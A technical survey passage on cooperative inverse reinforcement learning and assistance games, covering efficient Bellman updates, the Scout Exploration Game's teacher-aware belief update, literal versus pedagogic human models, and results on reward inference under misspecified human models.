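Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the rules from the search. Value iteration, the standard exact method, works backwards from the end of the task, so at every step the solver already knows how a given robot plan would respond to each of the person's actions. The person knows θ, so the solver can calculate what the person would do and need not try every rule:

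V_σ(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · V_σ(a_H)(s′, θ)

Here σ is a robot plan, a_R is its first action, and σ(a_H) is the rest of the plan once the person has done a_H. The sum runs over the possible next states s′. If the person chooses noisily, an average weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities replaces the maximum. Any other model in which choices depend on Q-values would also work. The solver now searches over |A_R| actions, which is three in the small kitchen regardless of the number of recipes. Malik and colleagues prove that the result is still optimal when the person is perfectly rational.

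| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. Adding a third ingredient raised the modified update's time to five seconds, while the standard update had not finished after two hours. The modified update also improved approximate solvers. With four ingredients and four recipes, a tree-search planner limited to 30,000 samples averaged a value of 0.63 with the modified update and 0.43 without it, though both figures varied widely.

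Even with an exponential saving, POMDPs remain hard to solve in general. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still describe planning over beliefs as intractable while a robot is running. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a version in which the person and the assistant play many short rounds and the person's preference can change between them. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. They prove that unless RP = NP, which is widely believed to be false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward in the long run. They also give efficient algorithms that reach that share.

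Designers therefore take shortcuts. For example, CLIPS, the system of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, uses a rule called Q_MDP to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. The rule takes little computation because it plans as if all uncertainty will be gone after the next step. For the same reason, it gives the robot no incentive to ask a question when asking has a cost. CLIPS kept two likely goals within reach in cases where a planner that pursued one at random could have made the other impossible. But it also acted confidently when its belief was wrong.

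Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify games in which the optimism of Q_MDP is justified. If each goal has its own action that identifies it, and the person loses no reward by choosing that action, one move reveals the goal and a single round of reasoning gives the optimal solution. Computing time then grows only in proportion to |Θ| · |A_H| · |A_R|. The block task meets these conditions, but a task in which one action is best for two goals does not. Another shortcut is to fix the person's policy in advance, which turns the game into an ordinary POMDP. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does this for conversational assistants, using a language model to simulate the user.

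### How much the robot's interpretation adds

Malik and colleagues compared the effects of the person's teaching and the robot's assumptions by pairing different kinds of simulated people and robots in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. When the person taught, the pairs made the right dish in more than 90% of games on average. When the person acted as if alone, they succeeded in about 70% of games if the person was perfectly rational and 40% if the person was noisy. In this kitchen, the robot's assumptions about the person mattered much less than whether the person taught. Even a robot that expected a perfectly rational person to act as if alone succeeded every time with a perfectly rational teacher.

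A pilot study had 12 participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. Each participant played with two virtual robots, one that used the assistance-game solution (the CIRL robot) and one that used IRL, in an order that varied between participants. Each game had three ingredients, two steps and two to five recipes, and participants played one game with each robot at each number of recipes. The robot moved first, and participants could not finish a dish without its help. The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer".

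The CIRL robot completed more dishes over all the games, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robots performed similarly with two, three and four recipes, and the CIRL robot did significantly better with five, a result based on 24 games. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL robot and nine found it easier to work with, though the labels may have influenced them.

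Many participants reported behaving much the same with both robots. One said that she chose ingredients with either robot "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". If people teach even a literal robot, it gets some of the benefit of teaching, which is consistent with the simulation and with the similar scores in the easier games. The study suggests that people are willing to teach in two-step tasks, but it is weak evidence that a robot needs the complete assistance-game solution to benefit from that teaching.

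### When the person cannot see the robot's belief

To teach well, the participants had to guess what the robot believed, but the equations of Fisac and colleagues assume that the person knows this belief and treat errors as noise. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the person knows the robot's belief. Its algorithm, PFHDP, models the person as having a separate estimate of that belief and choosing actions based on the estimate.

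The algorithm maintains the estimate with a particle filter, which represents uncertainty with a set of samples, or particles. It starts with 100 particles, each a guess at what the robot might believe. After each step, it updates every guess as the robot would update its own belief, then weights the guess by how likely a robot with that belief would be to take the action the robot actually took. Finally, it draws a new set of 100, copying higher-weighted guesses more often. For example, if the robot reaches for the tomatoes, guesses in which it considers soup likely become more common.

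The robot has no access to the person's estimate either, so its planning and belief update use its own belief instead, on the grounds that the two will eventually agree. The robot therefore still plans as if the person could see its belief. Li and colleagues have removed that assumption only from the person's side.

They tested PFHDP in a kitchen and on a grid, averaging ten runs and comparing it with three other algorithms, including two versions of Malik and colleagues' method. PFHDP brought the robot's belief closest to the person's true preference and earned the highest average reward in the two largest kitchens, those with eight and ten recipes. All the people in these tests were simulated and Boltzmann-rational. When an algorithm had a joint value function, the simulated person used that same function to choose actions, so the person behaved as the robot assumed. The results therefore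 do not show that PFHDP would help someone who reasons differently.

Li and colleagues also varied the person's rationality coefficient β, starting with a mismatch between the robot's belief and the person's estimate of it. The two never agreed with β = 0.5. They agreed after about 260 steps with β = 1, 140 with β = 5 and 80 with β = 10. Even 80 steps is a long time to convey a choice of dish. The robot could also still be wrong about the person's preference after the two agreed. Its belief in the true preference ended higher with β = 5 than with β = 10, which Li and colleagues attribute to highly rational people producing fewer teaching actions.

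Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found something similar when they varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be. The robot learned most at a middle setting. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed perfect rationality, too many reward functions predicted the same route. But in the four-recipe kitchen of Fisac and colleagues, the perfectly rational teacher did best. The most useful degree of rationality seems to depend on the task and the algorithm, so these simulations don't support a general rule.

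### Moving to a new task

The Bellman update is the same for soup and building blocks, but the designer has to rewrite nearly everything in the table of the game's parts. The designer lists the possible parameters, as for inverse planning, and if θ is a set of weights, also chooses the features they apply to. On the grid, this means deciding which points matter and how reward changes with distance from them. The transition model must include details such as the fact that only the robot can purée.

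Smaller choices also affect the answer. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat placements that differ only by position or rotation as one action, because a Boltzmann model that counted each separately would assign too much probability to whichever kind of move had the most variants. They have the person move first, whereas in Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example the person sees the robot's move before choosing. Neural networks can now approximate solutions to much larger games, but researchers still have to define the game.

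The rationality coefficient β must also be reset whenever the rewards change. It appears in the formulas only multiplied by Q, so its meaning depends on the scale of the rewards. A β of 5 in a kitchen where a finished dish earns 1 point describes the same person as a β of 0.5 in one where the dish earns 10.

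## A hand-designed system tested with people: the Scout Exploration Game

The assistance-game experiments relied mostly on simulated people, but *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested a hand-designed system on 135 real participants. Each participant commanded three simulated robots in an online game. The robots had to use about sixteen rounds of yes-or-no answers to work out what the participant wanted, without first training on other people's games.

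### The game

The robots, called scouts, must get from a base in one corner of a 20-by-20 map to a destination in the opposite corner. Each tile stays hidden until a scout comes near it. The scouts have four goals: saving time, investigating devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles and collecting gold. Each goal has a weight, and the weights add up to 100%. Only the participant, who plays the commander, sees the weights. The study used seven sets of weights. Four had one dominant goal, two had two equally important goals, and one gave weight to every goal except collecting gold.

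The commander cannot tell the scouts these weights or move them directly. In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects it. A scout follows an accepted route as far as it can. After a rejection, it makes a new plan using the team's updated estimate of the weights and acts on it without asking again. If scouts did ask again, the commander could keep rejecting routes until the right one came up, and the scouts would never need to understand the goals.

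### How an answer changes the weights

The scouts rate a joint plan τ with a linear value function:

V(τ) = θ · f(τ)

The features f(τ) are four numbers, each giving how much of one goal the team is expected to achieve by the end of the game, and θ contains the four weights. Yuan and colleagues use "value function" for the weights alone. Because part of the map is hidden, the scouts sample possible versions of it, simulate the plan on each and average the results.

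Because V is linear in the weights, averaging it over every set of weights the scouts consider possible gives the same answer as computing it once with the average weights. The scouts therefore only need to store four averages, but they keep no record of how uncertain those averages are, which a full probability distribution would provide.

The scouts propose the plan they currently rate highest. Active learning, in which a learner chooses its own questions, would usually select the most informative proposal. Yuan and colleagues point out that this is often the plan the scouts are least sure about, and that proposing it could make them look unreliable. A proposal that reflects their current estimate also lets the commander see what the scouts have misunderstood. For example, if all three routes ignore suspicious devices, a commander who cares about devices knows what to correct.

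The belief update has two levels. At level 1, the scouts take each answer literally, as a judgement on the route. They assume that the probability of a "yes" to scout i is

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ · θ · dᵢ))

Here dᵢ is the difference in features between the candidate plans that include scout i's route and those that leave it out. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options. The scouts then change the weights a little in the direction that makes the commander's actual answers more likely:

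g(m) = β₁ · Σᵢ (mᵢ − pᵢ) · dᵢ

θ ← θ + η · g(m)

In these formulas, m is the commander's set of answers, mᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The scouts then adjust the weights, if necessary, to keep them positive and make them sum to 1.

At level 2, the scouts also assume that the commander is teaching them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers. The imagined commander predicts how literal scouts would change their weights after each combination, and favours those that would bring them closest to the true weights θ*:

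q(m) ∝ exp(−β₂ · ‖θ + η · g(m) − θ*‖²)

The scouts can therefore learn from the answers the commander could have given and didn't, much as a pragmatic listener learns from the words a speaker avoided. Yuan's dissertation derives the complete update by maximizing the product of the two likelihoods:

θ ← θ + η · g(m) + 2β₂η² · (g(m) − E[g(m′)])

The expectation E is the average of g over all possible combinations of answers m′, weighted by q. Since the scouts don't know θ*, they substitute the weights they reached after the level-1 step.

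### A worked update

This illustration uses only invented numbers and has two scouts instead of three. The weights start at 0.25 each, with β₁ = 1, β₂ = 10 and η = 0.1. One scout proposes a detour for gold, and the other proposes a detour to a device. Each detour gains one unit of its goal and loses one unit of time. With equal weights the gain and loss cancel, so the scouts assign a probability of 0.5 to a "yes" for each proposal.

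The commander rejects the gold and accepts the device. The rejection contributes +0.5 for time and −0.5 for gold to g, and the acceptance contributes −0.5 for time and +0.5 for devices. The time terms cancel. After g is multiplied by 0.1, the update raises the weight on devices by 0.05 and lowers the weight on gold by 0.05.

For level 2, the scouts compare this pair of answers with the other three pairs. The formula for q gives the actual pair a probability of about 0.29 and each of the others about 0.24. The average step for devices across all four pairs is 0.026, compared with 0.5 for the actual pair. Multiplying the difference, 0.474, by 2β₂η² = 0.2 adds another 0.095.

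| Goal | Start | After level 1 | After level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Devices | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.395 |
| Exploration | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gold | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.105 |

So the assumption that the commander is teaching almost triples the change. The literal step shrinks as the scouts predict an answer more confidently, but the extra step stays the same size, because pᵢ cancels when the formula compares one possible update with another. Even an answer the scouts fully expected therefore keeps pushing the weights in the same direction.

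### What changes during play

The scouts do learn during the game, but the rule by which they learn never changes.

| Part | Fixed by the designers | Updated during play |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a plan | The four features and the linear formula | The four weights |
| Belief update | Both likelihoods, β₁, β₂, the learning rate and the equal starting weights | Nothing |
| Map | How well scouts can see nearby tiles | What each tile probably contains |
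| Explanations | The templates | Which kinds of template this commander prefers |

Every game starts from equal weights, so the scouts would begin again from nothing with a commander they had already worked with.

The system adapts its explanations separately. In *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), an interview published by the Beijing research institute BIGAI, Gao says that the user "gives feedback on the proposals and rates each explanation". The system uses these ratings to predict which kind of explanation will satisfy the user next. It can also shorten a message it has already given. Yuan and colleagues took the idea of shortening messages from animals that turn an action into a signal through repeated interaction, such as chimpanzees that raise an arm to start play-fighting. This signal is a convention because two chimpanzees develop it between themselves.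 In the scout game, by contrast, the designers wrote the short forms in advance.

### Where the extra step comes from

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, had already developed the two-step update as a general method. In each round, a teacher who knows the true parameters looks at a small batch of examples and the learner's current output for each, then picks the example that should bring the learner closest to those parameters. A naive learner takes only an ordinary gradient step on that example, while a teacher-aware learner adds a second step based on how the example differs from the rest of the batch.

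The proof that the teacher-aware learner converges no more slowly than the naive one, up to a small error, holds only under certain conditions. For instance, the chosen example must actually be more useful than the runner-up, the learner's own estimate must also rank it first, and the batches must cover the data evenly. Nobody can guarantee that a human teacher's choices will meet such conditions.

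Twenty university students took part in a test of whether the method works with people. Each student taught the rewards on five maps of 25 squares, once to a naive learner and once to a teacher-aware one, in random order. In each round, the program drew arrows on ten random squares, and the student chose the arrow they thought would help the learner most. On all five maps, the teacher-aware learner collected more reward than the naive learner, and its estimates ended closer to the true rewards (p < 0.01 on every measure). The teacher-aware learner did less well with students than with the algorithmic teacher it was designed for.

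When a program chose arrows at random instead, the teacher-aware learner lost its advantage and its results varied much more, because it treated random choices as deliberate. The strength of the assumption, β, also needed tuning. In the tests with algorithmic teachers, β ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 depending on the task.

This is better evidence for the extra step than anything in the scout study, because the same people taught learners with and without it. But the students had an advantage over the scouts' commanders, because they could see on screen the learner's current estimate of every square and the moves it would make.

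### The experiment with commanders

In the scout study, Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned psychology students to three groups. The first saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief reason, such as that a route was among the fastest 1% the scouts had considered. The third saw the routes, the brief reason, and a fuller explanation of what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' weights were changing.

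The main measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the goals pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the scouts' weights and the true ones | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| When people's estimates of the scouts' weights settled | No improvement | 75% of the game | 50% of the game |
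| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

If we ignore ties, these correlations mean that the scouts ordered about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Both groups with explanations did significantly better than the group without, but the difference between brief and full explanations was not significant. The scouts' estimates converged within about four rounds, a quarter of the game. The correlations then stayed well below 1 for the remaining twelve rounds, so more answers of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

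People took longer to understand the scouts. Every two rounds, they used sliders to estimate the scouts' current weights. From the middle of the game onwards, the group given full explanations made more accurate estimates than either of the other groups. The estimates of the group given no explanations were no better at the end than at the start (p = 0.78).

That result casts doubt on the level-2 update's assumption that the commander can predict how each answer will change the scouts' weights. Commanders who could not tell what the weights were could hardly do this. That may be why the scouts learned least from them, but these commanders may also have found it harder to judge whether a route was good, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

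Full explanations helped people understand the scouts but did not clearly help the scouts understand people, and they added about ten minutes to the game. Yuan and colleagues suggest that commanders may have had no attention left for the extra detail. Another possibility is that a rough understanding was enough to find the best of only eight combinations of answers.

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so people may have had little reason to distrust them, whatever the scouts said.

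Some features of the analysis limit what the correlations can show. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 148 participants. They then removed 13 more whose alignment results were outliers, seven of them from the full-explanation group. Excluding people for unusual outcomes makes the results look more consistent than they were. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the weights. Scouts that gave time 30% of the weight would score the same as scouts that gave it 90%, as long as both ranked the goals correctly, although they would choose very different routes. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether better alignment improves performance in the game, leaving that to later work.

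The study's main limit is that all three groups commanded scouts with the same planner and belief update, and only the explanations differed. No group had scouts that used level 1 alone or a learned update. The study shows that a hand-designed update can extract a useful ranking from a few answers by people with no special training, but it does not show whether a learned update would have done better or worse.

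### Changing the task

Yuan and colleagues expect the same model to work with "minor modifications" wherever performance depends linearly on the weights. As in an assistance game, someone would still have to supply new features and a new task model. For a nonlinear value function, the designers would also need to replace the formula for rating plans and the gradient g. Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood and interpreting answers at two levels would stay the same. But the single set of average weights might no longer be enough, because the value at the average weights can differ from the average value.

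The scouts' model of the commander used the same β₁ and β₂ for every participant, no matter how carefully that person answered. Yuan and colleagues suggest that if a person played several games with the same robot team, with different maps and weights, the robots could replace this universal model with one fitted to that person.

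## Wrong assumptions about the person, and how far learning can replace them

The scouts treated every answer as if it were meant to teach them, and would have done so even if a bored commander had clicked at random. A mismatch between the partner model a machine assumes and the partner's actual behavior is called a misspecification. More observations don't correct it, because the machine interprets them all through the same wrong model.

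### A person who was not teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that watches a person walk to a goal and has to work out whether the grass is off limits, knowing that the pavement is always allowed. A literal person cares only about reaching the goal, so they walk on the grass half the time if it is open and never if it is off limits. A pedagogic person also wants the robot to learn that the grass is open, so they always walk on it when it is.

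Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is open and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes that people do this half the time if the grass is open and every time if it isn't, so its belief that the grass is open falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is teaching and concludes that the grass is off limits. If the person was literal and the grass was open, they chose the pavement at random, and the pragmatic robot is now certain of something false. Allowing for teachers who slip up 5% of the time barely helps. The pragmatic robot's belief that the grass is open then falls to about 0.05 after one walk on the pavement and 0.0025 after two, compared with 0.2 after two for the literal robot.

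An errand with invented payoffs shows how this affects the robot's score. Crossing the grass earns 3 points if it is open and loses 1 if it is off limits, while taking the pavement earns nothing. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot still expects to gain 1/3 of a point by crossing, so it crosses. The pragmatic robot stays on the pavement. The table gives each robot's average score when the grass is equally likely to be open or off limits.

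| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic person | 1 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs always rank in the same order, apart from ties, in any game where both players share the payoff. A pedagogic person with a pragmatic robot comes first, because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. A pedagogic person with a literal robot comes second, because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. A literal person does best with a literal robot, so that pair comes third and a literal person with a pragmatic robot comes last.

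They take this as a reason to prefer literal robots. But the ranking compares pairs with different people, and a designer can only choose the robot. In the example, using a pragmatic robot with a literal person loses 0.25 points, and using a literal robot with a pedagogic person loses 0.5, so the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than a third of people are pedagogic. The theorem shows which mismatched pair scores lower, but not which wrong choice of robot loses more points relative to the right one.

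The evidence from real people favours the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The tiles came in three colours, each of which was either harmless or deducted 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own walk. The others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points. The literal robot inferred the reward function more accurately when people were only doing the task. It also did slightly better when they were teaching, though that difference was not significant.

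One reason is that people asked to teach don't always do so. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

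The pragmatic robot was also no more accurate with a better model of the person, a blend of the literal and pedagogic models that predicted people's moves far better than either alone. Milli and Dragan construct a small case to show how improving one part of a belief update can make the whole update worse while another part is still wrong. The case compares two models on nine observations, three from people with one goal and six from people with another. The first model matches each group's actions exactly, and makes the data four times as probable as the second model does. Yet the second assigns the true goals a higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.125. This is because both models start from even odds, although two thirds of the observations come from the second goal, and the second model's error happens to offset the error in the prior. With the correct prior, the first model assigns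 the higher probability, 0.148 against 0.128.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic robot for the control it gives the person, rather than for its accuracy. In their block task, a careful person can always steer the pragmatic robot to either shape, but cannot sway a literal robot whose starting belief in the tall shape is above 2/3. This argument depends on the person knowing which block sends which signal.

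### From an error in the model to an error in the reward

Those robots chose from a short list of rewards. If the reward can vary continuously, a slightly wrong model of the person could in principle make the inferred reward wrong by any amount. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies when this happens. It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's true action probabilities π* and the assumed ones π̃, which is 0 if the two agree. The reward's error is the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the parameters θ̃ that best explain the observed actions under the assumed model.

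Their first theorem applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest possible error. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data. In one example, a person with an extreme reward is a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action from a very narrow band, and the one action the robot saw lies in that band. There is no reason to expect real people to differ from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset.

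The second theorem bounds the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

It has two conditions. First, exactly one reward must best explain the person's behaviour. Second, under both the true and the assumed model, each action's probability must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, which means that its logarithm curves downwards by at least c. Roughly, if raising a parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the second condition.

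They also work out how large the model's error can be for particular biases. If the robot assumes a discount rate γ̃ and the person's is γ*, the error is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. The bound is linear in the mismatch, which sounds reassuring. But with five actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, it comes to about 9.1. A model that simply gave all five actions equal probability would never have an error above log 5, or 1.6, so at this setting the guarantee is empty.

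The experiments are more encouraging. In small grids and a lunar landing game, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning. Smaller errors in the robot's model of the person went with smaller errors in the reward it inferred. The same was true when they trained a policy to imitate 10 real players and gradually mixed it into the robot's model. However, the robot had to infer only one number in each case, such as the position of the landing pad.

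Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors are harmless given unlimited data, and their conclusions are more pessimistic. If the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. If the reward only has to identify the best policies, the model also works for anyone who takes the best action most often. A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error. None of the standard models can guarantee a correct result if the discount rate or the account of how actions change the world is wrong.

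To see why the discount rate matters, consider a made-up example in which a reward function has three added terms: a bonus of 900 for entering the kitchen, a penalty of 100 for each step spent waiting there and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving. For a person with a discount rate of 0.9, these terms cancel. Going in and straight out again, for example, brings 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. The person behaves as if the terms weren't there, so a robot that assumes a rate of 0.9 can never infer whether they are. But a person with a rate of 0.95 loses 50 by going in and out, and scaling up all three terms together can make that loss as large as one likes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that however small the error in the discount rate, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

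The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues' first condition excludes the kitchen terms, because rewards with and without them would explain the behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate reply that real problems rarely have a single best explanation. They also object to squared distance as a measure, because it treats a very small reward and its exact opposite as close together. Their own theorems, though, concern guarantees over nearly every conceivable reward, whereas a designer who lists six recipes has already ruled out strange bonuses at the kitchen door. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may remove some of the negative results, provided the true reward is still included, so the hand-written list offers some protection here, though it is a limitation in other respects.

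Even a wrong β is harmless only in some cases. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it rescales the inferred reward, which matters if the robot weighs the person's preference against a fixed penalty, such as one for asking a question. With little data, the direction of the error also matters. In the grid tests of *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), slightly underestimating the person's rationality was safer than overestimating it.

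Mistaking the kind of bias can do more damage. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), the robot inferred rewards much less accurately when it treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational than when it knew their biases. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same.

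### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants

If every fixed model is wrong somewhere, a robot could instead learn how the person makes decisions as well as what they want, but it would need more than the person's behaviour to separate the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. Even a robot that knows the person's policy p(R) perfectly cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner produces that policy.

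The most troubling alternative is the exact opposite of the truth. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

If p maximizes reward, −p minimizes it. A person who wants the cup and walks towards it therefore acts just like a person who hates the cup and always does the worst thing by their own standards. Watching them in more kitchens doesn't help to tell them apart, because they act alike in every kitchen.

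When two explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so preferring the simpler pair can't separate the true pair from its opposite. An absurd pair, such as a person who wants nothing and follows the policy out of habit, may even be simpler than a realistic one. Every pair has to contain the information in the policy, and this absurd pair contains little else. A realistic pair would also have to specify the person's biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic pair needs a longer program, but the argument about opposites doesn't depend on this.

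The argument rules out learning both parts from behaviour with no assumption beyond simplicity. It doesn't rule out predicting behaviour, and its premise is that the robot already does this perfectly. A robot that only has to keep out of a cook's way needs to know where the cook will go next, not why. But prediction isn't enough when the robot has to do something the person hasn't done, such as fetching the cup, because the person who wants the cup would want the robot to fetch it and the person who hates it would not. Asking them doesn't remove the need for a further assumption, because an answer is also behaviour, and the robot has to assume that people mostly say what they mean.

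That assumption can be quite weak, however. If the robot knows on one occasion that the person wants the cup and sees them walk towards it, the robot can discard the perverse planner, as long as the person plans the same way on other occasions. Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions". They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what somebody else wants.

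### Learning the planner

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two sets of added assumptions. Both include the assumption that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The first adds that the robot knows the reward in some of those tasks, and the second adds that the person is close to optimal.

In both cases, the robot represents the person's planner as a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers approximate the repeated updates of exact planning. With the first set of assumptions, the robot trained the network to match the person's actions on 7,000 grids with known rewards. It then held the network fixed and inferred the rewards of 1,000 other grids by adjusting them until the predicted actions matched the person's. With the second set, it first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour,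 then adjusted the network and the rewards together on 8,000 grids.

The people were simulated and came in twelve kinds. Six acted without noise: one was optimal, two overvalued immediate rewards, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table gives averages of the published results. Each figure is the reward an ideal planner would earn by using the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

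| Robot's model of the person | Without noise | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, fixed model | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning how the person behaves worked better than assuming it, mainly because learning never failed badly. Assuming optimality worked just as well with noise-free people, but with two kinds of noisy people that assumption earned less than 9%. The clearest gains from learning came with noisy people who overvalued immediate rewards, where learning with known rewards earned about 99% and the Boltzmann assumption earned about 76%.

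Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning was "dwarfed" by the loss from using a network as the planner. With an optimal person, the exact planner earned 98% and the learned networks 87% to 89%. Their full results support this conclusion only when the person acts without noise. With noisy people, the exact planner lost far more from its wrong assumption than it would have from the network's approximation.

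They also tried joint training without the near-optimal start. This version was the best at predicting an optimal person's moves in new grids, with 72% accuracy compared with 64% for the version with that start, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned less than 3% of the maximum. It had learned to predict behavior without inferring the right rewards, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

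### Learned models of people since 2019

The loss from network planners turned out to be specific to that method. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner and trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. One part of the network condenses a few examples of behaviour into a description of the task, and another uses that description to predict the reward in any state. The method scores close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it infers rewards even from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allow.

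Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method approaches the best possible inference for the kind of behaviour it was trained on, which could include gestures that achieve nothing by themselves. But it needs training examples with known rewards, and the people it is later used with must behave like the people in those examples. If the training data came only from people doing a task, the method would again misinterpret a user who starts teaching.

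Other recent methods change the assumptions without removing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the probabilistic model with a stated limit on how far each person falls short of the optimum, and looks for all the rewards that fit. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) keeps inverse planning but estimates how a person's limited attention biases their choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for people comparing pairs of language model outputs, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less.

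*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues that earlier methods treat a person's policy as fixed, even when they learn the person's weaknesses. It studies how to infer what someone wants while they are still learning the task. Anyone new to working with a robot is still learning, so their early mistakes may be weak evidence of how they will plan a week later.

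## Learning both functions in a referential game

The methods in the last section fit a model of the person to behaviour recorded or simulated beforehand. Two agents can also learn by playing together, each fitting its functions to what the other does. Yuan and colleagues train the speaker and the listener of the three-object game this way. The speaker learns a belief-update function and a value function, and the listener learns a belief-update function and a policy. Because the inference that "blue" probably means the sphere isn't programmed in, the pair has to learn it by winning and losing.

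### What each agent learns

Both agents have a belief-update network with the same structure but separate weights. The network encodes each candidate as a list of numbers, adds these lists together to describe the whole table, and attaches the sum to every candidate. From this and the word, it computes a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate, which serves as the likelihood. The last step, Bayes' rule, is coded by hand, so the network learns only the likelihood. The likelihood can depend on what else is on the table. For example, "blue" can count for less as a name for a cone when no other cone is present.

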